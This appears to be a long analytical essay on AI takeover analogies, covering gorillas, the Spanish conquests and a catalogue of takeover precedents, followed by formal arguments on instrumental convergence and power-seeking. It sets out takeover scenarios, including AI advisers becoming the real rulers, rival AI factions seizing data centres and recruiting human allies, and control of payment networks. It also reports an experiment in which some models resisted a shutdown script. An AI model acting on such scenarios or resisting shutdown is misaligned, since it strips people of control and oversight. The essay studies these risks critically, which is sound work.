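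The plural version supports a weaker conclusion. Takeover requires lasting control, and it isn't obvious that humans control the future of gorillas in that sense. What happens to gorillas depends on what humans do, and gorillas can't change that, but nobody directs the outcome. Many governments and conservation groups want gorilla numbers to rise, yet the numbers have kept falling. Similarly, many separate AI systems could deprive humans of control without any of them having the sort of control that humans lost. This distinction may not matter to people who care mainly about whether humans keep a say in their own future.

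### When the stronger side disagrees

Human disunity has also helped gorillas. While some people were hunting them and cutting down their forests, others were paying guards to protect them. *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared mountain gorilla groups with different levels of protection between 1967 and 2008. Groups that were used to people, and that staff monitored daily and vets could treat, grew by about 4.1 per cent a year, while groups with only conventional protection, such as ranger patrols, shrank by about 0.7 per cent. There are now more than a thousand mountain gorillas.

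If AI systems have different goals, some of them may side with humans, as some humans guard gorillas. Such protection isn't assured, since as far as anyone knows nobody guarded mammoths. But people could do more than gorillas to secure it, because they could build systems for the purpose, make agreements with them and reward them. The gorillas did nothing to recruit their guards and were lucky that humans find them appealing.

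Disunity on the stronger side can also make things worse for the weaker side. A single owner of all the forests in central Africa could decide to stop felling trees, but if one of many logging companies stops, a competitor may fell them instead. Even if gorillas had been able to talk, they could not have saved themselves by bargaining with one human. Many separate AI systems might be just as hard to bargain with, unless they could coordinate much more easily than people do.

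### Whether intelligence explains dominance

The argument so far assumes that humans dominate because of their minds. AI Impacts lists several objections to this, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. If intelligence generally led to dominance, each animal species would control the less intelligent ones, and no such pattern exists.

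Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, asks whether general intelligence helps a species at all over the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Sharks have survived at least four of the five largest mass extinctions. Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it.

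But Klotz mainly measures how long a lineage lasts, while the second-species argument is about power over others. He accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary power to pursue their ends. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a very long time, but people still catch them by the hundred thousand to draw their blood for medical testing. A species could also gain control of the world and then destroy itself, which wouldn't undo the harm to the species it had displaced.

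The moth and mouse examples are more troublesome. A supporter can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, perhaps when members of a species can plan together and improve their tools from one generation to the next. Elephants and chimpanzees would fall below it. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves only one species above the threshold, which is weak evidence for a general rule about what more intelligence does.

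Another objection on AI Impacts' list is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a category. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but this gives it no power over people. Russell answers a related claim, that "smarter than" is meaningless because intelligence has so many dimensions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this hasn't helped them. An AI could therefore displace people even if it were worse than them at some things. However, Russell's answer doesn't identify which abilities matter, and the calculator example shows that not all of them do.

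The objection most relevant to unity is that humans dominate other species because of culture rather than individual intellect. People store what they learn in language, books and tools, so each generation can build on the knowledge of the last. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this account, humans displaced gorillas collectively, by drawing on shared knowledge, rather than through the intelligence of any one person.

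In his 2015 talk, Bostrom replies that accumulated technology is the proximate cause of human power, but that something had to make the accumulation possible. He estimates that 250,000 generations separate humans from their last common ancestor with apes like Kanzi. Since complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, he infers that fairly minor changes to the brain made the difference, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. His argument doesn't settle whether the important changes made people better at solving problems alone or at learning from one another.

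It may not matter much for AI, because AI systems could have a culture too. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents can form groups and use or invent technology. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers also train present systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so these systems don't start from nothing.

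The culture objection is therefore strongest against the version of the comparison that involves a single AI. If individual brilliance doesn't produce dominance, a lone superintelligence resembles humanity less than Bostrom's wording suggests, unless it can do the work of a whole society by itself. A large population of AI systems that learn from one another resembles humanity more closely. These systems would need ways to pass on what they know, but they need not be united to do so, since human societies have passed on knowledge while fighting one another.

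### Building the second species

A participant in the online discussion *Are We Their Chimps?* objects that the two situations are not closely analogous because chimpanzees did not build humans, and sees little reason to expect an AI's psychology to resemble a human's. Carlsmith considers this difference more important than the problem with chimpanzees and mice. People will control many aspects of how they build AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People might use that control to prevent AI from wanting things that conflict with what they want, which would remove the fourth step of the argument regardless of how many AI systems there were. Carlsmith leaves open whether that control will be adequate.

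A separate comparison, between evolution and AI training, bears on that question. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people who use contraception evidently don't have leaving descendants as their overriding goal. An AI that developers train towards one objective might likewise end up with a different goal. Carlsmith finds this sort of comparison "somewhat sobering". One objection is that people learn throughout their lives, so a person born today has learned in a different environment from a Stone Age person. The difference in their behaviour therefore resembles a difference between two training runs, rather than the failure of one trained system in a new setting. Both sides are arguing about what goals an AI will acquire, and the comparison assumes that it will acquire some. It doesn't assume that AIs will be united, because training could give each system a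 different unwanted goal.

Some critics would prefer people to stop using such analogies as arguments. In 2024, one of them collected ten comparisons from discussions of AI risk, including an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. The critic argued that these comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems but leave the audience with a detailed and false picture of them. People also choose the comparisons selectively. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may grow up to attack its owner, could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. The critic expected many AI systems to arrive gradually and fill jobs that people had designed for them, while people inspected the systems and selected the ones they liked.

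This is a good objection to the idea of a lone adversary, which a listener can pick up from Bostrom's talk without noticing that he has given no argument for it. The objection is weaker against the plural version, since the critic also expects AI systems to be numerous and everywhere. The plural version and the critic's view differ mainly over whether the systems will want things that people don't want them to have.

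One reply to the critic was that forecasts without analogies also depend on comparisons. Nobody can examine future AI systems, so someone who calls a forecast a straightforward extrapolation is assuming that the future will resemble recent trends. An explicit analogy at least lets other people see the comparison and attack it. That seems right, but some comparisons are still better than others. People bred retrievers, but not chimpanzees, over many generations to be easy to live with. AI is closer to the retriever in that respect, although breeders had the advantage of always being more capable than their dogs.

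## What the comparison with conquest assumes

Comparing AI to the conquistadors relies on goal-directedness more heavily than comparing it to a species does. Hunters could wipe out the mammoths without meaning to, but a conquest requires people who want to rule a place, plan how to do it and change the plan when it goes wrong. It is less clear how much unity the comparison needs, because the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century often fought one another, and most of the soldiers who brought down the Aztec empire weren't Spanish.

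### Small forces, large empires

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo explained that he wrote his essay on the conquests to challenge a simple model of takeover. In this model, an AI starts in a laboratory with hardly any resources, so it can win only if some godlike advantage makes it stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such advantage. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords.

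Kokotajlo draws four lessons, each about something the conquerors succeeded without. They had few resources and only a modest edge in technology and cunning, they knew very little about the places they invaded, and they were disunited.

Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and neither Spain nor Portugal committed close to its full strength to these wars. The technological gap was smallest in the Indian Ocean, where Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, so he thinks strategic and diplomatic skill must also have mattered, and he attributes that skill to experience. His follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, adds that Pizarro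 interviewed Cortés before setting out for Peru, while the Incas had heard nothing about what happened to the Aztecs.

The lesson about disunity matters most here. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. Cortés left some men to guard the captive Aztec emperor, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Pizarro's side fell into civil war. Afonso captured the port of Malacca against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander, and later lost his post because of rivals at home.

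Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that the conquistadors could complete these conquests while so busy backstabbing each other. He also wonders why they could split the locals into factions when no local ruler did the same to them. He partly credits cunning, but adds in brackets that the conquistadors "presumably were united in the ways that mattered". He then infers that AIs could conquer the world "even while competing fiercely with each other".

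His bracketed remark would be true of almost any side that won. It helps with AI only if we can work out which ways mattered.

### What could have united them

The important factor may have been that each expedition had one commander. Cortés's men could split up, regroup and build a fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan because most of them obeyed him. When his control lapsed, they nearly lost everything. While he was away at the coast, the men he had left in the city massacred unarmed Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, the Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June 1520, and Aztec warriors killed half of them, along with thousands of their native allies.

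Command seems to have mattered more than loyalty to any particular commander. The fight between the two Spanish forces at the coast killed fewer than twenty Spaniards, and most of the men whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés then agreed to follow him. Quarrels like this did the conquerors little harm because the losers could join the winners, and this one left Cortés with a larger force.

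The quarrel in Peru was bloodier. Pizarro's faction fought that of his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and executed Almagro in 1538. Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro three years later. Spanish rule survived both deaths, so it didn't depend on either man. But by the time the factions fought, the Spaniards had captured and killed the Inca emperor, occupied the capital and survived a great siege. The conquest took forty years and was still unfinished, but its most dangerous part was over. If Pizarro's 168 men had split into two factions on the way to meet the emperor, they would probably have achieved nothing.

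The conquerors also had a common interest, since every Spanish faction wanted Spaniards to rule. Some Inca nobles fought alongside one Spanish faction against another, but whichever faction won, a Spaniard would be in charge. Rivals can be united in this sense without any agreement or contact, as long as none of them wants the weaker side to keep control. Many AI systems with different goals could be united in the same way, unless some of them wanted humans to stay in charge.

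A third possibility is the crown. Kokotajlo thinks that claiming to represent a powerful king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. The king's help was modest during the early fighting but mattered more for keeping what they had won. When the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. More Spaniards kept arriving, while his own followers lost heart. Since a takeover means lasting control, AI systems might likewise need a way to settle disputes after a victory, or at least to keep those disputes from letting humans regain control.

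Under any of these explanations, the conquerors needed much less unity than a single agent has. They needed command within a band of a few hundred men for a year or two, and after that they mostly needed their rivals not to prefer native rule. In a 2023 online discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Kokotajlo similarly doubts that AIs would have to coordinate with one another very much to take over. The person who started the discussion expected most AIs to work for or with some group of humans, but agreed that humans could lose power even if AIs weren't especially good at coordinating.

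### Whose war it was

Many historians would reject the puzzle that Kokotajlo starts from. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The books instead examine how people of many origins formed complicated alliances, each for their own reasons.

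Kokotajlo's own figures support this view. By his count, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521. Spaniards therefore made up roughly one per cent of the winning side. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size.

Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, argues that the Spanish invasion would have failed without native allies, above all those from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards when they first arrived in 1519, then joined them and supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge. Restall (2023, first published 2003), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, goes further, arguing that native people saw the conquest as a civil war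 of their own in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role.

Kokotajlo counts winning over the allies as part of the conquistadors' cunning, but local leaders were cunning too. Dyck reports that Restall now regards even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, because in many cases local leaders forged the alliances. So one answer to Kokotajlo's question about why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards is that several did. The rulers of Tlaxcala used them to destroy Tenochtitlan. According to a Kirkus Reviews article on Restall's work, the Aztec emperor Montezuma also thought he could use the Spaniards to shore up his own rule.

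The Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies. Carballo suggests this happened because the Spaniards and their allies understood alliance differently. A dominant Mesoamerican city usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone, and the allies expected something like that from the Spaniards. But Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. The Tlaxcaltecs negotiated partial self-government for the rest of the century, within what Carballo calls an exploitative system, and many other allies did worse.

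The conquest of Mexico therefore had two stages. A coalition whose members wanted different things won a war, and then one member gained control over the others. Winning the war needed very little unity, but gaining control afterward needed a party that had kept its own aims throughout the war while its allies misread them.

Kokotajlo's own scenario for AI follows the same pattern. He imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and somehow the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Humans supply most of the force, so the scenario doesn't require many AI systems. But the systems do need goals that ruling would serve, and they must keep those goals from the start of the war until after the victory. An adviser that only answered the questions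 it was asked would leave the winning humans in charge.

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a claimant persuades people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight, and people support whichever claimant they expect others to follow. This model also requires some coherence, because people can't safely ally with a party whose aims keep changing or rally behind a crowd that has no spokesman. A set of AI systems that wanted to gain power this way would have to look like one party to its human allies, at least for a while.

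### Whether the loser has to be united

The conquered empires were in some ways more unified than the conquerors, and this made them easier to take over. Inca commanders kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro had captured him. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* lists this among their serious mistakes. A commenter on that post argues that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed fairly new and very unpopular empires, and that the Spanish had far less success against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture. Spanish forces in Yucatán spent years making unreliable alliances with one noble family after another, and for a long time did not control the whole peninsula.

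Unity can also help a defender. When American warships arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Japanese government had advance warning from the Dutch, and its real ruler stayed away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence and modernised. The difference seems to be whether a central authority knows enough about the newcomers to avoid capture.

Humanity today has nearly two hundred states and no single ruler, which makes it more like the Maya than the Inca. But people also depend on systems that cross borders, such as payment networks and the Internet, and a party that gained control of these might not need to capture a central ruler. The comparison with Peru is most worrying if a few institutions, or a few AI systems, already make decisions that everyone else follows.

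The same reader in that discussion thinks "conquest" is the wrong word, because for a long time the Spaniards controlled much less than they claimed. Restall similarly argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo replies that what matters for AI is when the losers last had a realistic chance of throwing the conquerors out, not how long the conquerors took to reach every village. His test is the right one for a takeover, but it's hard to apply. The last native rebellion against outside control in Mexico ended only in 1933, and nobody can say with confidence when rebellions stopped having a realistic chance.

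### How much smallpox did

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, raised the most important objection to Kokotajlo's account. He argued that the American empires fell mainly because of disease rather than the actions of agents. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza, which people in the Americas lacked. By some estimates, the population eventually fell by 90 per cent or more. Barnett also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa's interior only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. In his view, people who worry about AI should learn from the conquests that pandemics are dangerous, and should spend less time on small advantages in weapons or cunning.

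Kokotajlo's main answer was that disease makes such conquests only slightly less surprising. If a small force with a modest advantage takes over a region 10,000 times its size after disease has killed 90 per cent of the population, it has still taken over a region 1,000 times its size. He also pointed out that disease had no part in Afonso's victories. Barnett replied that Afonso had mostly taken ports, and that a society that loses nine people in ten is left with less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, its fields go untended, and it may hardly exist as a society.

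Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed less than this suggests. Barnett agreed that small groups with slight advantages can sometimes take over large areas, but denied that such advantages are often enough on their own. Kokotajlo at first limited his essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories.

The evidence from Mexico partly supports both sides. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* puts deaths in the outbreak of 1520 and 1521 at between a third and a half of the population. This is far below the 90 per cent that the two men argued about, which describes the total loss after many later epidemics. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* reports that Tenochtitlan lost 40 per cent of its people in a year, and argues that Cortés could not have taken the city without smallpox. But it puts his force at perhaps a thousand Spaniards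 and indigenous allies. If he really had 80,000 or more, this low figure makes disease look more necessary than it was.

Smallpox also killed leaders on both sides, including Cuitláhuac, who became the Aztec leader around the time his people drove the Spaniards out, and Maxixcatl, one of the Tlaxcaltec rulers who had allied with Cortés. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports predicting, before he read further, that he would give Cortés more than a one in ten chance of winning without the disease. After reading, he thought the chance might even be above one half, because Cortés had effectively ruled through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived. He was relying on a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott, whose influence Dyck would like historians to escape. Prescott told the story as a drama with brave and resourceful Europeans as its heroes,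 so he is not an ideal judge of how much they owed to luck.

Barnett's case is stronger for Peru. Smallpox spread overland ahead of the Spaniards and probably killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro arrived just after one of them had won. Pizarro needed that war and did nothing to cause it, though Kokotajlo can fairly say that civil wars are common.

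The more smallpox explains the fall of the American empires, the less the conquests have to do with unified agency. A virus has no goals, and the Spaniards didn't understand how it spread. If smallpox was the main cause, the empires' fall was partly unplanned, and closer to what happened to the gorillas than to a clever campaign. Anyone who uses it as a precedent for AI would then have to say what could harm humanity as smallpox harmed the Incas, and whether an AI would have to plan it.

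### Conquerors in a hurry

One writer on AI risk concludes instead that rivalry among Europeans could save the weaker side. The Aztecs would probably have lost in the end to a determined campaign, and because European power in the Americas was growing, Spain could have improved its odds by waiting. But Cortés wanted to conquer Mexico himself, so he couldn't wait and let another European do it first. He attacked early with a small force, and with slightly worse luck he would have lost.

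The writer imagines several factions of AI systems, each growing stronger relative to humans and each hoping to dominate. The first faction to seize poorly defended resources, such as data centres, would gain an advantage over the others but would also start a war with humans, perhaps before it was strong enough to win. Each faction therefore has to weigh the danger of striking too early against the danger that another will strike first. If one miscalculates, or decides that a poor chance is better than none, humans might defeat it.

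Rivalry would also give AI factions a reason to seek human help. An AI certain of winning wouldn't need human allies, but one that had to win before its rivals were ready might need them as badly as Cortés needed Tlaxcala. The writer thinks such a faction might keep its promises to allies to earn a reputation for treating friends well. It might also terrorize everyone else, because a faction that is unsure of winning has more reason to frighten people into submission than one that can't lose.

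The evidence from Mexico is mixed on whether such promises would hold. The writer believes that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, while Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed those allies and broke their treaties with them. Tlaxcala's partial self-government supports the first view, but Tlaxcala had to keep campaigning for it, which supports the second.

This version of the comparison assumes that AI systems are divided into factions with very little unity between them. If they all acted as one party, there would be no race and no need to strike early. It also assumes that each faction is strongly coherent. A faction has to have lasting goals, forecast its own strength and that of its rivals, and choose when to act, which takes more foresight than most human organisations manage. Finally, as the writer acknowledges, it assumes that no AI quickly pulls far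 ahead of the others.

Defeating the first AI faction may help humans less than it seems. The Aztecs inflicted terrible losses on Cortés and drove him out of Tenochtitlan, but he returned within a year because he had somewhere to recover and allies who still wanted the city destroyed. Humans would benefit from their victory only if they used the time it gave them and no other AI faction or group of people gave the losers a refuge.

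Conquerors who fight each other can still win as a group. The forum post *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* uses the example of a pre-industrial tribe whose territory two industrial nations have visited. A commenter objects that colonial powers cooperated very little, racing and fighting each other while local peoples picked sides. That is broadly true, and picking sides did help some peoples for a time. But by 1914, European powers about to go to war with one another ruled almost all of Africa.

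### Fifteen precedents

People draw on other precedents besides the conquistadors. In 2026 the same writer published a catalogue of precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, produced with what the writer describes as extensive help from AI. The catalogue isn't a reliable source for the history, but it is a useful sample of how people build takeover analogies because it presents many of them in the same form, a past event followed in nearly every case by a lesson about AI.

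The takeover section has fifteen entries, counting the six famous leaders who share a paragraph as one. The table sorts them by who won, based on the catalogue's description of each case.

| Type of victor | Entries | Number | Did the winners have to be one unified party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Otto von Bismarck; Sam Altman at OpenAI; six leaders including Napoleon and Genghis Khan | 3 | Yes |
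| Force under command | Pizarro; Portugal's fleets and trading posts; the Normans; the Bolsheviks | 4 | Yes |
| Company | The British East India Company | 1 | Yes |
| Coalition | Cortés and his allies; the Manchu conquest of China | 2 | Only at its core |
| Rival powers | European states in Africa | 1 | No |
| Unplanned population | Humans over other species; settlers in Australia; invasive species on islands | 3 | No |
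| Tool | Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | 1 | No, though its makers did |

Eight of the fifteen need a unified party, and ten do if a coalition with a unified core also counts. The other five don't.

Some of these placements are debatable. The catalogue presents Pizarro's men as a small, well-coordinated force, but his Andean allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 during the siege of Cuzco in 1536, so a historian might list him under coalitions. The Australian entry emphasises settlers seizing land, although the British government founded the first colony and sent soldiers to it. Moving both entries would leave the number that need at least a unified core at eleven. These numbers don't measure frequencies, because the writer was looking for successful takeovers.

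Even the eight clearest cases don't require a single fixed goal. The East India Company set out to trade and ended up collecting taxes and commanding an army, which its directors in London hadn't planned from the start. The catalogue treats this drift as part of the warning. The leaders didn't act alone either. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, largely because most of the staff threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them. His return depended on hundreds of people with their own reasons, though the catalogue describes him as a single strategic agent.

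Stuxnet doesn't fit the pattern at all. The worm searched for particular industrial controllers, destroyed centrifuges and sent false readings to the operators. It did what its makers designed it to do, and any power gained from this was theirs. It is a precedent for people using software as a weapon, and would be one for AI takeover only if the software had aims of its own.

The lessons are more uniform than the events. Eleven of the fifteen entries end by comparing the victor to one AI system, and only three refer to several systems. The entry on invasive species draws no lesson about AI. In the entry on Africa, rival states bargain over a continent, but the lesson compares them all to a single misaligned superintelligence. The entry on Australia also compares the settlers to one superintelligence. The East India Company was a single organisation, yet its entry compares it to a number of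 "artificial systems". The number of AI systems in each lesson has little to do with how many parties won in the past, so a reader who pictures a lone machine got that idea from the lessons rather than the history.

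## What instrumental convergence requires of an agent

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with goals will do, and it doesn't depend on what happened to the Aztecs or the mammoths. It assumes goal-directedness, so it does not apply to a machine that pursues nothing. It is less obvious how much coherence the claim assumes, because Bostrom's statement of it combines several claims that require different things of the agent.

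### From useful to pursued

Thorstad splits the argument into three claims of increasing strength.

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for many different goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

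Goal Realization is hardly about agents. Power can be useful for many goals whether or not anyone seeks it, just as a map of London would help with thousands of errands even while it lies in a drawer. Goal Pursuit does require agency, because to seek power for its usefulness, an agent has to recognise that power would help it achieve its goal and act on that. It also has to still have that goal when it gets the power, or the effort will have been wasted.

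Even an agent that does all this may decide that power isn't worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources. Gallow thinks the phrase blurs the difference between what would be good to have and what is rational to pursue. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

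An agent's other goals can also hold it back, as Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing a bank. Thorstad adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that we can't predict whether an agent will try to stay switched on unless we know how it weighs its goals against each other. An agent with many goals can still be coherent if it weighs them the same way every time, so instrumental convergence doesn't need the single narrow goal that Amodei objects to.

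An experiment that Thorstad discusses shows how little it can take for an agent to pursue what is useful to its goal. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a list of maths problems, then told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that switched them off. Three of the most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still managed to answer further problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The models needed no ambition beyond their task to behave as they did, because being switched off would have interrupted that task.

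### A fork with three outcomes

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to outcome A. The right branch leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose B or C. We have no idea what the agent wants, so we assign the three outcomes random utilities, drawn independently from the same range, with no ties.

The agent goes left only if A is the best of the three. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. It goes right more often because the outcome it wants is more often there, not because it values choice itself.

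If the right branch leads to *k* outcomes instead of two, the probability of going right is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 90 per cent with nine outcomes and 99 per cent with ninety-nine. If the left branch is "switched off" and the right branch holds everything the agent could do if it stayed on, almost every agent with random goals will avoid the left branch.

Gallow gives a similar example in which an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random in the same way, it will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

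These numbers depend on how we count outcomes. If we divide A into "A on a Monday" and "A on a Tuesday", there are two outcomes on each side and the probability of going right falls to 1/2. But an agent that doesn't care about the day would value both versions of A equally, so giving them independent utilities would be a mistake. The count is meaningful only if the outcomes differ in ways the agent might care about.

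### Counting reward functions

The best-known formal result, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), generalises the fork using Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Its actions determine the probabilities of where it goes next, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

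Turner and colleagues count permutations of a reward function, which lets them avoid saying which goals are likely. Suppose a reward function gives 5 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. There are six ways to distribute these numbers among the outcomes. A gets the 5 in two of them, so an optimal agent goes right, towards B or C, in the other four. They prove more generally that if the options behind one action contain a copy of the options behind another, then under certain conditions at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem doesn't establish how large the majority is.

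They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate *γ* determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

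This matches the fork because A's chance of losing to the better of B and C equals the average value of the better of B and C. The two are equal because a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has, for example, a 0.7 chance of being below 0.7.

In these models, shutdown usually cuts off an agent's other options, so the theorems imply that optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. If the rules of movement stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the score, staying alive is still better under most reward functions, because going towards a ghost leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

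The results apply only to optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. An optimal policy is fully coherent, because it is optimal for the same fixed reward function in every state.

Thorstad objects to the counting by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favour going there, so engineers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would notice that all of Dreamland is much the same and treat it like being switched off. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would want, and the original argument about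 shutdown loses its support too. This problem, which also arises when A is divided into Monday and Tuesday, doesn't refute the theorem but makes it a poor way to predict what agents will do.

He also doubts that permutations describe how anyone comes to have goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who enjoys robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Including blackmail and murder adds many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Developers likewise don't shuffle an AI's goals at random. This is a fair objection to Turner and colleagues' count, but it concerns which goals AI will have rather than how coherently AI will pursue them.

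### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a more general model. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Its utilities are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, every pattern of utilities is possible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

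Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He means that it concerns how the agent pursues its goals, though not what those goals are. He also makes the standard assumption that the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising them.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even take a small risk to get it. Extra money or energy might come close to this, if it helps with the agent's goals. Survival usually qualifies as well, because a surviving agent could typically do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

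Real choices are rarely this neat, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two devices. The first device lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves an even chance of the other two. The second lets the agent pick one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and gives the others 1/5 each. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and the third worthless should use the first device, which guarantees success, instead of the second, which gives it a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes should use the second device, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Which device confers more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

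### When the choices don't fit together

The agent at the fork may not be coherent. We can model this by tossing a coin to decide its preference between each pair of outcomes (A or B, B or C, and A or C) instead of giving the outcomes utilities. Six of the eight equally likely results are ordinary rankings from best to worst. The other two are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

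Suppose the agent predicts what it would choose at the second fork and compares that with A. It then goes right in four of the six ordinary rankings, the familiar 2/3, and left in both circular cases. For instance, an agent with the preferences just described likes C more than A, but it goes left because it knows it would pick B over C on the right, and it likes A more than B. Overall, the agent goes right in four of the eight cases, so the preference for having more options has disappeared.

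If a coherent agent prefers B to C, that is some evidence that it ranks B highly, and therefore that it also prefers B to A. But if each comparison is decided by a separate coin toss, a preference for B over C is no evidence of a preference for B over A.

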